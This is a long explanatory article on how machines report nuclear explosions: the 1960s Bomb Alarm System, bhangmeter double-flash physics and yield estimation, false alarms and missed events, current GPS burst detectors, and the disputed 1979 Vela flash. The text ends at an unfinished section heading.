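# Automatic reports of nuclear explosions and attacks: how machines make them, how they fail, and how people check them

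## What is an automatic report of a nuclear explosion?

An automatic report of a nuclear explosion is a message from a machine telling a command centre that a nuclear weapon has gone off. Sensors pick up the light, radio pulse, X-rays or ground shaking that an explosion produces. A circuit or computer then decides whether a nuclear weapon caused the signal and sends the result over a communications line without waiting for a human observer. The US military shortens "nuclear detonation" to NUDET and uses the word for both the event and the report of it. The simplest reports indicate only that a nuclear explosion happened near the sensor. Fuller ones add the time, location and size of the explosion. Today the United States relies largely on sensors aboard its GPS satellites. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the US weapons laboratory that helps build the system, lists the time, location and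 yield (energy released) among the things policy makers would need to know at once.

Related systems watch for missiles in flight. A message from either kind of system is an alarm, whether or not it is true. A false alarm reports an attack or nuclear explosion that did not happen, and a missed event is a real one that the system fails to report. Both errors were already a practical concern in the Bomb Alarm System of the 1960s, the first national network that the United States built to report nuclear explosions. The system was simple enough that a reader can follow the whole path from a flash of light to a lamp on a general's map.

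### The Bomb Alarm System

The Air Force wanted a quick and certain way to know whether Soviet bombers or missiles had hit American cities and bases. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, this knowledge would help leaders both decide how to respond and avoid launching missiles by mistake.

The second use mattered because a base destroyed by a bomb stops answering the telephone, and so does a base whose telephone line has failed. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* retells a case from the journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, in which one failed AT&T switch cut off a major command post and convinced military leaders that an attack had taken place. The problem was worst at the large radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and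 later Fylingdales in England. An attacker had good reason to destroy these first, so a sudden silence from one was alarming, though almost uninformative on its own.

The radar coverage also had a gap. In January 1964 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for air defence and missile warning, believed that the Soviet Union could send missiles over the Antarctic and strike North America before anyone detected them, in which case the first sign of the attack would be an explosion.

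Western Union, the telegraph company, began designing the network in 1959. Each sensor was a small white canister on a telegraph pole or a building, with photocells behind a lens of the type used in lighthouses. The photocells fed a circuit that responded to the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, a short pulse of light followed by a slower, longer one. Clarence Deibert, the engineer in charge, wrote in 1963 that this pattern distinguished a nuclear explosion from every natural source of thermal radiation. The museum describes the sensor as insensitive to lightning, sunlight and electrical surges.

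The sensor only had to send its message before the explosion destroyed it. Light from a bomb five miles away reaches the lens in under thirty microseconds, and even a large bomb's double flash reaches its second peak in about a second. The blast wave takes roughly twenty seconds to arrive. A sensor much closer to the explosion would have had far less time, or none, so Western Union put three sensors around each target, in a triangle with several miles between them. If the bomb destroyed one, the other two could still report.

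In normal times every sensor sent a steady tone along commercial telephone or telegraph lines to a nearby station. As Atlas Obscura describes, this tone meant green, or no explosion. When the circuit recognised a double flash, it sent two different tones in quick succession, and the display turned red. A failed sensor sent no tone, which was distinct from both the green and red signals. This was sensible, because if a loss of tone had signalled an explosion, every broken wire would have looked like a bomb.

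The displays were large electronic maps of the whole network. NORAD, the Pentagon, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and other headquarters had them. SAC controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. By the start of 1967, NORAD (1967) counted 12 display facilities, 6 master control centres and 99 "instrumented areas".

Sources differ slightly on the network's size and dates. In its history of 1962, published by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, the command listed 98 locations in the continental United States plus the radar sites at Thule and Clear. It recorded that the network became operational at 08:00 Greenwich time on 1 September 1962, after tests that ended in August. Four years later NORAD put the number of US locations at 97. According to the museum, the network operated from 1961 to 1967 but was complete only in 1962. Installation was under way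 in 1961, so that date probably refers to the first sensors on their poles and 1962 to the full network.

According to the museum, the network gave no advance warning, because it responded only after a bomb had exploded, and it depended on commercial lines that an attack could cut.

### From a flash to a judgement

It helps to separate the steps between an explosion and a decision, because a system can do well at one and badly at the next.

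*Detection* means registering a signal above the background, here a jump in the photocell's output. *Discrimination* means deciding what kind of event produced the signal, which the Bomb Alarm circuit did by checking for the two pulses. *Notification* means getting the result to the people who need it, here by tones, wires and a red lamp. Next, in *attack assessment*, a responsible commander judges whether an attack is under way and, if so, what kind. *Damage assessment* means estimating what an explosion has destroyed and whom it has harmed.

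Some purposes require only the first steps. *Nuclear Bomb Alarm Systems*, an article in the trade journal *Electronics*, describes a device from the US Army's signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth that recognised a nuclear explosion in its immediate vicinity and switched on automatic equipment to protect underground installations. It gave neither the location nor the direction of the explosion. That information is useful to a president, but not for protecting a bunker in the second or so before the blast arrives.

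As first built, the Bomb Alarm System reported only that a nuclear explosion had occurred and where. A red lamp showed the location, because each triangle of sensors belonged to a known target, but not the explosion's yield or height. In the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the US armed services, tried to get more information from the system. If enough lamps turned red, their pattern across the map might show whether the attacker was aiming at cities, industry or military forces. According to NORAD, a JCS study group concluded that a properly arranged network might show how heavy an attack was and what form it took, except in the very worst conditions of general war, and that few other sensor systems offered that possibility.

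The proposal was to fill the network to its capacity of 120 sites. When officials reviewed the list in June 1966, they found that 34 sites were at bases that were due to close or had lost importance as targets. They settled on 100 sites and chose 34 replacements, 20 military and 14 urban or industrial. With too many sensors at obsolete airfields and too few in cities, the network would have given a distorted picture of an attack even if every sensor had worked perfectly.

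In 1959 NORAD sent the Joint Chiefs its criteria for automatic NUDET reporting, and in 1960 the Department of Defense told the Air Force to develop a second system, which became 477L. The Bomb Alarm System relied on light alone, while 477L combined optical sensors with seismic sensors for ground shaking and electromagnetic sensors for the radio pulse. General Electric won the contract for a prototype in February 1962. The plan in The Black Vault's document had four sensor sites around Washington, D.C., at Benton in Pennsylvania, Manassas in Virginia, Hermanville in Maryland and Thomas in West Virginia. Benton would also have a data processing centre. Results would go to NORAD, SAC, the Atlantic command, a presidential site and several other points.

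A later national phase was to cover target areas in the United States and Canada and report the location, yield and height of each burst. These quantities allow people to assess an explosion's effects as well as raise an alarm. Yield and location roughly determine the area of destruction. Height affects both blast and fallout. A fireball that touches the ground draws up soil, which returns as heavy radioactive fallout, while a high burst produces much less fallout nearby.

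The prototype was due to enter service in 1963 but didn't start until 1 July 1964. In December, NORAD reported that its display unit had been out of action for 100 days since July, including 82 consecutive days for lack of parts. SAC announced that it was turning its equipment off until someone explained how the system was supposed to be used. Meanwhile MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, was studying how far planners could relax the national phase's accuracy requirements for yield and height. Planning for that phase ended in the first quarter of 1965. By NORAD's account, a main reason was that existing technology would not deliver enough for its cost, and tests had also shown that the prototype's data were unreliable. The prototype shut down on 27 February 1966.

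A manual system took the place of the more ambitious machine, which was meant to produce fuller reports. Teams of observers were to note explosions and contamination and pass their reports to reporting stations, which relayed them to NORAD. Staff there would evaluate the reports and, where appropriate, warn the Joint Chiefs and other headquarters by voice. The simpler machine, which reported only one thing, stayed in use.

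### The blackout of 1965 and the crash at Thule

On 9 November 1965 a power failure across much of the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada left thirteen Bomb Alarm sites unable to report a nuclear explosion. The Air Force's Air Defense Command first thought the sensors had lost power, but its investigation concluded that the power had failed at the relay stations along the lines. Western Union then began installing diesel generators at all major relay stations and offered to pay for backup power for one of the three sensors at each site.

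This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent sensors or channels. If three sensors are miles apart, a bomb that destroys one leaves the others working. But if all three send their tones through the same relay station, a power failure there cuts off all of them. Backup power at the sensors would not have helped in 1965, because the fault was not in the sensors.

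Many popular lists of nuclear mishaps include a more dramatic version, in which circuit errors turned two of the displays red during the blackout and a civilian emergency centre went on full alert. NORAD's history of the following year describes the lost sites and the repairs but no red signal. That is weak evidence against the story, because the passage covers only backup power and the network's inability to report. The outage also created the opposite danger from a false alarm, since the network would have missed a bomb on one of the thirteen areas that evening.

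The second case is the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule on 21 January 1968. The aircraft caught fire in flight and came down on the sea ice seven miles west of the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in all four went off, but safety mechanisms prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's…* (2026). The bomber was there to keep the BMEWS radar site under visual surveillance, according to The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1968 A B-52 Crashed in Greenland With Four Hydrogen Bombs* (2014). The National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* adds that this monitoring was secret.

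The claim that the crash set off Thule's bomb alarm is best treated as unconfirmed. It comes from Wentworth, who in 2002 passed on the recollections of a late friend, a contractor in the base's submarine cable building. In this account, the aircraft hit the alarm's cable, a false detonation report went to the United States, and SAC raised its alert until communications came back. The friend was well placed to hear about such an event, and Thule did have sensors in 1962. But the story is second-hand and more than thirty years late, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with other evidence. A severed cable should have produced silence, not the two tones that meant red. The story says the bomber "narrowly missed" the cable building, but the wreck was seven miles from the base. And if the museum's dates are right, the network had closed the year before.

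In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan uses the same crash as a case study in redundancy. His concern applies whether or not the alarm sounded. The bomber was an extra safeguard, because its crew could check whether the base was still there if contact with the radar failed. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close to the base, contact with the bomber would have ended, contact with the radar might have ended too, and a working bomb alarm would have shown red. A commander could have had three seemingly separate signs of an attack, all caused by one accident. The alarm would have been correct that a nuclear weapon had exploded, so a true report of an explosion can still lead to a false attack assessment. According to the fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers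 in the air, the day after the crash.

### Where to set the threshold

Every automatic alarm has a threshold, the strength or quality a signal must exceed before the alarm reports an event. Suppose a sensor gives each signal a single score, which is higher the more the signal resembles a nuclear explosion. The alarm misses a real explosion if it scores below the threshold, and gives a false alarm if something else scores above it. Lowering the threshold detects more explosions that are small, distant or obscured by fog, but it also causes more false alarms from other flashes. Raising it does the reverse. With a given sensor, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires more sensors or a better measurement, such as one that records the shape of the flash as well as its brightness.

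If a system has several sensors, its designers must also choose how many have to agree before it reports an explosion. Suppose three sensors form a triangle, as in the Bomb Alarm System. In this invented example, each sensor has a 10% chance of missing a real explosion and a 1% chance of responding falsely to some disturbance, and the sensors make their errors independently.

| Rule for declaring an explosion | Chance of missing a real one | Chance of a false alarm per disturbance |
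| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one sensor responds | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two respond | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three respond | 27% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree cuts the chance of a miss from a single sensor's 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.03%, but only if the sensors err independently. If a surge hits a line that all three share, they may respond together, and the chance of a false alarm rises back towards 1% whichever voting rule is used. Sensors can also fail together and miss an explosion. In the blackout of 1965, no voting rule could have helped an area whose sensors had all lost their connection.

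The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. A low threshold is right for an alarm that closes a bunker's doors, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed event may kill everyone inside. If the alarm might trigger a nuclear response, a false alarm could do more harm than anything else the system does.

### Explosions and missiles in flight

For a missile warning, sensors observe a launch or an object in flight, and a computer predicts where and when the object will land. A NUDET report concerns an explosion that has already happened, so it is stronger evidence than a missile warning but comes later.

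The time difference is a matter of minutes. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, says warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, or less on a short, flat path. During the Cold War, Britain, which was closer to Soviet launch sites, planned for about four minutes between confirmation of an attack and the first impact. Every other step, including checking the warning, reaching the leader, deciding and passing orders, has to fit into the remaining time.

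Launch on warning means using those minutes to fire one's own missiles based on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The argument for it is that missiles in fixed silos may not survive the first explosions, but the evidence may be wrong and a launched missile cannot be called back. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes both American and Russian missiles as ready for launch within minutes of a warning, and points to the risk that the warning is false. A commander who waits for a NUDET report removes most of that risk, but must absorb the first explosions and may lose some of the weapons needed to respond. Waiting is easier with missiles on submarines at sea, because an attacker cannot easily find them.

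A partial remedy for those who do not want to wait so long is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an event with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Some minutes later, a radar detects radio waves reflected by the missile or its warheads. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might cause a false detection by the satellite, but it returns no radar echo. In the mid-1960s, when NORAD's missile warning rested on radar, the Air Force was already developing a complement to BMEWS called 440L, with radio transmitters in the Far East and receivers in Europe that would detect launches from beyond the horizon. Using two kinds of sensor protects well against errors specific to one of them, but much less well against a fault in a computer or communications line that both use. Present-day command centres have a formal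 procedure for such checks.

A network of explosion sensors adds a third kind of evidence, which is useful even when nothing explodes. Suppose a radar predicts an impact on a base at ten minutes past the hour. If the sensors around that base are still sending their steady tone at a quarter past, and so are those around the other predicted targets, the warning was almost certainly false. A commander could have seen this from the green lamps on the Bomb Alarm map, if he could wait until after the predicted impacts.

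## How does a sensor recognise a nuclear explosion by its flash?

The photocells of the Bomb Alarm System and the optical sensors now aboard US satellites rely on the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere. A light sensor built to recognise this pattern is called a bhangmeter. American scientists developed it during their atmospheric tests. It can also be used to determine the bomb's yield from the timing of the flash.

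### Why the fireball brightens twice

*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979) describes a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952. (One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) The light reached a first peak about 0.3 milliseconds after detonation, fell to a minimum at 12 milliseconds and reached a second peak at about 130 milliseconds. The two peaks were similarly bright, but the second lasted about a hundred times longer and carried about 99% of the radiated energy.

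A nuclear bomb releases its energy in less than a microsecond and heats its own materials to tens of millions of degrees. At that temperature they radiate mostly X-rays, which the surrounding air absorbs within a few metres, and this heated air forms the first fireball. According to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a shock wave forms at the fireball's edge once its average temperature has dropped to about 300,000°C. In a 20-kiloton explosion this takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and the fireball then has a radius of about 12 metres.

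The shock wave compresses a thin layer of air so strongly that it glows. Air hotter than about 8,000°C also blocks visible light, so at this stage the glowing shell hides the much hotter gas inside it.

How much light the shell gives off depends on its size and temperature. If the fireball were a perfect radiator, which it roughly is, its total output would be

P = 4πR² × σT⁴

where R is its radius, T its absolute temperature and σ a physical constant. At first the growth in area outweighs the cooling, and the fireball brightens. But the temperature enters as a fourth power, so the cooling soon wins and the light fades even though the fireball is still growing. That is the first peak.

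When the shell has cooled to about 3,000°C, it starts to let light through. This is the minimum, about 11 milliseconds after a 20-kiloton explosion. More of the hot interior then shows through, and the apparent surface temperature climbs back to about 7,700°C. Photographs of the Nevada test show a fireball 200 metres across at the minimum and 355 metres just before the second peak. Between those moments the area grows about threefold and T⁴ about 36-fold, so the formula gives a roughly hundredfold rise in output. After that the interior cools, and the light fades for good.

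The design of the bomb has little effect on the flash. Once the fireball has taken in a large mass of air, its growth depends almost entirely on the yield, so a sensor can use the same test to recognise bombs of very different types. The rise of the first pulse is a partial exception. Wright and De Geer (2017) note in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that a computer model may need details of the weapon's design to reproduce it.

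A chemical explosion should produce only one flash. According to the handbook, its temperature reaches at most about 5,000°C, which is too low to make air opaque. No opaque shell forms around a hotter core, so the light should not dip and recover.

### From a light curve to a decision

A bhangmeter is essentially a photocell with a device that records brightness over time. The United States launched the Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for nuclear tests, and put bhangmeters on the later ones. The first peak of a nuclear flash lasts a few milliseconds and the second can last for seconds, so these sensors spaced their samples logarithmically, close together at the start and further apart later. Recording began when the light passed a trigger level. Lightning and other harmless causes triggered the Vela sensors hundreds of thousands of times, so a trigger alone was not enough to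 justify an alarm.

The physics and the published analyses of Vela signals show which features of a signal matter. The exact limits for accepting a signal are not public, because officials removed information on the satellites' capabilities before releasing the relevant reports.

One test is how quickly the light rises to its first peak, which takes a fraction of a millisecond in a nuclear explosion. A signal can fail by rising too slowly or, like some of the unexplained Vela signals, too sharply. The light must then fall well below both peaks without going out, because the shell is still glowing at its dimmest. Two separate flashes with darkness between them don't fit. The second pulse must also be far longer than the first and contain nearly all the energy.

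The hardest requirement for a non-nuclear flash to meet is that its timings agree with each other. Analysts can derive a yield from the time of the minimum, from the time of the second peak and, probably, from the width of the dip between the peaks. In a real nuclear explosion, the results should roughly match. Suppose a signal has its minimum at 12 milliseconds, like the 19-kiloton Nevada test, and its second peak at 870 milliseconds, as expected for a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) explosion. Either timing could come from a nuclear explosion, but no single explosion could produce both.

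### Reading the yield from the timing

A larger explosion takes longer to go through the same stages. *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, another chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook, gives the time from detonation to the second peak, for bursts below about 15,000 feet, as

t ≈ 0.0417 × W^0.44 seconds

where W is the yield in kilotons. The handbook also estimates that the fireball has given off about 80% of its heat and light by ten times this interval, which serves as a rough measure of the length of the pulse.

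| Yield | Time to second peak | Rough length of pulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kiloton | 0.042 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 kilotons | 0.115 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 1,000 kilotons | 0.87 seconds | 8.7 seconds |

To estimate an unknown yield, an analyst rearranges the formula: W ≈ (t / 0.0417)^2.27. The large exponent magnifies errors, so a measured time that is 10% too long gives a yield about 24% too high. In the Nevada test, the second peak at 130 milliseconds corresponds to about 13 kilotons, but the actual yield was 19 kilotons. The second peak is broad and its exact time is hard to determine, especially for yields below about 100 kilotons. Barasch regards the time of the minimum as the better guide.

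Timing still has a great advantage over brightness for estimating yield, because a cloud between the explosion and the sensor barely changes when the peaks arrive. The cloud may remove most of the light, and an analyst who used brightness would then need to know how much was lost. If too little light gets through to trigger the sensor, however, it will miss the explosion altogether.

The height of the burst matters more. An explosion on the ground develops roughly like one of twice its yield in the air, because the surface reflects the blast back into the fireball. An uncorrected estimate could therefore be about double the true yield. At high altitude, the estimate would be too low. According to the handbook's formula for thinner air, a one-kiloton burst at 50,000 feet reaches its second peak after about 19 milliseconds. The low-altitude formula would give 0.17 kilotons for that signal,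 about a sixth of the true yield.

### What can imitate the flash

Lightning is the most common source of confusion, but Barasch argues that it is far weaker than a nuclear flash. The most violent strokes, known as superbolts, emit about a billion joules of visible light, but in a single short burst. To approximate a double flash, he imagines an ordinary stroke followed by a superbolt that lasts a tenth of a second, longer than any observed. Its peak power would be about 10 billion watts, while the second peak of a one-kiloton explosion reaches 4 trillion watts, 400 times as much. Barasch calls the nuclear signature "unmistakable" and writes that other sources can match either its power or its duration, but none is known to match both.

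That argument works for light sources on Earth but not for small objects close to the satellite, because a sensor measures the light that reaches it, not the power of the source. The Vela satellites orbited about 110,000 kilometres up. At that distance, even through clear air, the second peak of a one-kiloton explosion is about a fifty-millionth as intense as direct sunlight. A sunlit grain a millimetre across and a couple of metres from the sensor can reflect that much light to it. If the grain has a flat face and is turning, it can also produce a fast-rising glint about a millisecond long, much like the first peak.

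The test for such objects uses two sensors side by side. Vela 6911, one of the later satellites, carried two bhangmeters of different sensitivity, about 30 centimetres apart. Light from a distant explosion reaches both in the same proportion at every moment, so if an analyst plots one sensor's readings against the other's, the points should lie along one narrow line as the light brightens and fades. A nearby object appears at a different angle in each sensor's field of view, so the points stray from the line as it moves. The dispute over the flash that Vela 6911 recorded in September 1979 is largely about this comparison.

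Speed also rules out most passing meteoroids. At Vela's altitude they travel at 0.8 kilometres a second or more, so even the slowest would cover 80 metres in a tenth of a second and leave the sensors' view before it could produce a long second pulse. Slow fragments from the satellite itself are harder to exclude.

Cosmic rays and other energetic particles produce a signal by striking the sensor directly. One particle will rarely hit both sensors, so the check is whether the second one also responded. Wright and De Geer report that many of the unexplained Vela signals, particularly those from only one bhangmeter, could have had this cause.

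A meteor burning up in the atmosphere is bright and far away, so both sensors record it properly. Unlike an explosion, it moves. Its brightness depends on its passage through the air and any break-up on the way, and it has no shock front to produce the very short peak, dip and long recovery of a nuclear flash in the right proportions. The published work on recognising meteors automatically comes from civil satellites. *Bolide infrasound signal morphology and yield estimates* (2025) describes an algorithm, presented by Jenniskens and colleagues in 2018, that finds meteors in data from the Geostationary Lightning Mapper, an instrument on US weather satellites. The algorithm separates meteors from lightning by their ground tracks and by how their brightness changes over time. The data contained no nuclear explosions, so the result supports the method but doesn't measure how well a nuclear alarm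 would perform.

The Vela tests left well under 1% of triggers unexplained, even by the highest count. Sources put the number of unexplained signals, which analysts nicknamed the "Vela zoo", at anywhere from about 70 to several hundred. In the reports that Wright and De Geer reviewed, none of these signals had a double flash in both bhangmeters with the right timing and brightness to give consistent yields, unless the 1979 flash is counted among them.

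### A radio pulse, X-rays and gamma rays

Dual phenomenology helps with explosions as well as with missiles. A nuclear explosion ionises the air around it and drives large electric currents through it, which send out a radio pulse called the electromagnetic pulse (EMP). A sunlit grain sends out no such pulse, so if a flash and a radio pulse arrive together, a glint is a poor explanation for the flash.

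A lightning stroke somewhere else could still supply the radio pulse by chance. If a satellite's receiver picks up 20 lightning pulses a second, about 2% of all glints will fall in the same millisecond as one of them. Several satellites can greatly reduce this figure by checking that the flash and the pulse came from the same place. Lightning itself is harder to rule out this way, because it produces both light and radio waves. The power and length of the second peak are better evidence against lightning than the presence of a radio pulse.

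EMP was left out of the monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests mainly because lightning could cause false alarms, according to Ashkenazy, Lipshtat and colleagues (2016) in *Merging Infrasound and Electromagnetic Signals as a Means for Nuclear Explosion Detection*. They propose to combine EMP with infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which the treaty's stations already record. Infrasound can locate an event in the atmosphere but can't identify its cause. The EMP would identify the cause, and the location would rule out lightning from elsewhere. The team also says the pulse's spectrum distinguishes an explosion from lightning, but the Australian Space Academy, an educational site, describes the two as almost identical at very low radio frequencies beyond about 1,000 kilometres. Ashkenazy and colleagues call the remaining chance of a false alarm very low, but their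 abstract gives no figure. Locating the event by infrasound can take a few hours, so the method suits treaty monitoring better than warning of an attack.

X-rays would be stronger evidence, but they reach a satellite only from high explosions. At sea level, air absorbs about 90% of a bomb's typical X-rays within 35 centimetres. Thirty miles up, where the air is a thousand times thinner, they travel a thousand times further. Above about 51 miles, the air absorbs hardly any of the X-rays that travel upwards. Gamma rays penetrate further. Those travelling down from a high burst get to within about 15 miles of the ground before the air absorbs them, so a burst above that height can send gamma rays into space.

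These signals become available at the altitudes where the double flash disappears. In thin air the shock wave forms slowly and doesn't get hot enough soon enough to become an opaque shell that hides the fireball's interior, so the light doesn't dip.

| Altitude of the burst | Light | X-rays and gamma rays at a satellite | Radio pulse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 19 miles | Double flash | Very few, except gamma rays from the upper part of this range | For a burst near the ground, most intense within a few miles |
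| 19 to 51 miles | Dip gone by about 25 miles, then one short pulse | Gamma rays, with X-rays towards the top of this range | Strong over large areas of the ground |
| Above about 51 miles | One pulse, mostly from a glowing layer of air | X-rays and gamma rays | Can be strong as far as the horizon |

A satellite with only a bhangmeter could therefore record the light of an explosion at very high altitude and still reject the signal because it has a single peak. A satellite with only an X-ray detector would miss a bomb on a city.

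### The sensors now in orbit

Together, the current American sensors cover most of this range. Each Global Burst Detector is on a GPS satellite about 12,550 miles up. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, Sandia builds the optical sensors and the subsystem that manages all the sensors, while Los Alamos builds the sensors for EMP, X-rays and charged particles. Lawrence Livermore and The Aerospace Corporation independently check the computer models. The Department of Energy also lists a separate payload, the Space and Atmospheric Burst Reporting System, on another US government satellite.

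GPS satellites are convenient hosts for flash sensors because each carries an atomic clock. According to Space Academy, the payload records the precise time of each event, and comparing the times from several satellites gives the location. If one satellite records the flash a thousandth of a second before another, the explosion was about 186 miles closer to the first satellite than to the second. Each time difference places the explosion somewhere on a curved surface, and the surfaces from different pairs of satellites cross where it happened. In principle, four satellites are enough to find the position and time of the explosion, or three if it was at ground level.

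A timing error of a tenth of a millisecond changes the calculated difference in distance by about 19 miles, so a signal with a sharp beginning, such as the radio pulse or the first peak, is much more useful for timing than the broad second peak. A satellite on the far side of the world can relay its data through others in the constellation, so the report reaches a US ground station at once.

Sandia Lab News reports that the last of eight detectors in the present series, IIIA, went into orbit on 30 May 2025, and that the first of the next series, IIIF, is due for launch in 2027. NNSA had delivered five IIIF detectors by July 2026. Each has an optical sensor with about a million pixels that takes tens of thousands of frames a second, whereas Space Academy describes the older GPS sensors as having no imaging capability. At 20,000 frames a second, the 0.3-millisecond rise of the Nevada test's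 flash would spread over six frames.

Sandia's engineers expect the new sensor to be better at telling real signals from false ones. They don't explain how, but an image should help in several ways. A meteor would move from pixel to pixel, while a particle hit would probably light up only a few isolated pixels. A small flash would also stand out better against a sunlit cloud if the sensor no longer had to add up the light from the whole scene. None of these official accounts gives the false alarm rate of either generation of detector or the smallest explosion it can recognise, so outsiders can't check how large the improvement is.

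## Why is the flash of 22 September 1979 still disputed?

At 00:53 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Technicians of the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), the unit that watches for foreign nuclear tests, found the signal during a routine readout in Florida, where it was still the evening of the 21st. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), later evidence confirmed that all of them were nuclear explosions. No such confirmation came for this flash, which became known as Alert 747.

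### What the satellite recorded

Both bhangmeters on Vela 6911 were working and recorded light that rose to a first peak in a fraction of a millisecond, fell to a minimum at about 5 milliseconds and reached a second peak at about 53 milliseconds. The handbook formula gives a yield of about 1.7 kilotons for a second peak at that time. Even the White House panel that later doubted the signal agreed that three separate yield estimates from its timing roughly matched.

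The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design lifetime. Its EMP sensor had failed, so there was no radio pulse reading to compare with the flash. A third optical sensor, meant to locate explosions, needed a brighter flash and did not respond. The flash could therefore have come from anywhere in an area about 3,000 miles across, which included the southern tip of Africa, parts of two oceans and a small part of Antarctica.

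Two other Vela satellites recorded no flash, and neither did two Defense Support Program satellites, which watched for missile launches in infrared and also carried bhangmeters. Wright and De Geer suggest that the explosion was outside the satellites' view or that thick cloud weakened the light. Richard Garwin, a physicist who sat on the White House panel, points out in notes published as the Wilson Center's *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that analysts arrived at the label "South Atlantic" by ruling out the areas that other satellites could see. Because they had already used the lack of other detections to locate the event, it is hard to count it again as evidence against a test.

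### The second pulse

To check whether the light came from far away, the panel plotted the two sensors' readings against each other for Alert 747 and for 12 earlier nuclear explosions seen by the same satellite. The readings from the first pulse of Alert 747 lay on the same narrow line as those of the earlier explosions, but the readings from the second pulse deviated from it.

The more sensitive sensor recorded a second peak higher than the first, as in an explosion well above the ground. The other recorded two peaks of about equal height, as in an explosion at the surface. Such a mismatch suggests a light source close to the satellite, but the first pulse matched in both sensors, which suggests a distant source, so each side in the dispute has to account for evidence against its explanation.

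### The panel's case for a meteoroid

In October 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight outside scientists under Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT. Their terms of reference, headed *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, were to look for a natural cause, consider a technical malfunction and review any data that might confirm an explosion. They began work on 1 November, and by 9 November the White House science office had written in its *Evening Report* (1979) that early results had made it "somewhat skeptical", because the panel had found earlier non-nuclear signals that resembled nuclear ones in some key respects.

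The panel finished in May 1980 and concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, Press (1980) gave the CIA director three reasons: the lack of persuasive corroboration, the earlier non-nuclear signals and the discrepancies in the signal itself.

The panel's preferred explanation was that a small meteoroid struck the satellite and knocked loose a cloud of particles, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. A few fast particles would have produced the short first pulse, and the slower bulk of the debris would have produced the long second one. Because the cloud was so close, each sensor would have had a different view of it, which would account for the mismatch. The panel did not insist on this explanation and never developed it into a numerical model. One member told an interviewer that the panel had started out thinking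 the odds were four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against, which still leaves a 20% chance of a nuclear test.

The earlier signals, known as the "Vela zoo", support this explanation less than the panel suggested. Contractors at Mission Research, who analysed the flash for AFTAC, reported that no zoo event had a first peak like that of a confirmed nuclear test. None lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, while Alert 747 lasted 380.

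Wright and De Geer add a calculation that exaggerates the difference between Alert 747 and zoo events. In a sample of 83 zoo events, 39 were less than about three times as bright as Alert 747, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the chance that a zoo event meets both conditions is 39/83 × 3/83, or 0.017. They conclude that this should happen once in about 5,000 events, or nearly 1,400 years of observation by one sensor. But 0.017 is one in 59, which at the recorded rate of 83 events in 22.8 sensor-years means about once in 16 years. The sample should therefore contain one or two such events. The argument that Alert 747 was not a zoo event has to rest on the shape of the first pulse, the two sensors' agreement during that pulse and the consistent timings, and Wright and De Geer give no probability for that combination.

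Some other calculations cited against a meteoroid don't apply to the panel's proposal, because none of them modelled a cloud of debris from an impact. SRI International, a research contractor, estimated that two meteoroids passing the satellite would imitate the signal once in a billion years. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put the chance that a single meteoroid caused it at less than one in 100 billion. Mission Research considered a single fragment of the satellite and found that Vela 6911 would have had to shed more than its own volume before one piece took the right path.

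Wright and De Geer do consider the debris cloud. The satellite had 26 sides, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and only an impact on one of the six panels next to the sensors could promptly send debris into the sensors' view. Most debris from a brittle solar panel flies off at right angles to the surface, which here is away from the sensors. The faster spray consists of hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious reason they would produce two separate pulses. This is a serious objection, but Wright and De Geer had to judge the satellite's angles from photographs and drawings, and they didn't simulate an impact either.

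Laboratory experiments in the 1990s may explain some of the zoo signals. Teams from Sandia and the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory fired tiny particles at several kilometres a second into bhangmeter parts, including the sunshade. The resulting flashes rose very sharply, as some zoo signals did. The Alert 747 signal rose more slowly, and an impact inside one sensor's sunshade should not trigger the other sensor. But some of the sharply rising zoo signals did appear in both sensors, and Wright and De Geer have no good explanation for that.

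### Could background light have distorted the signal?

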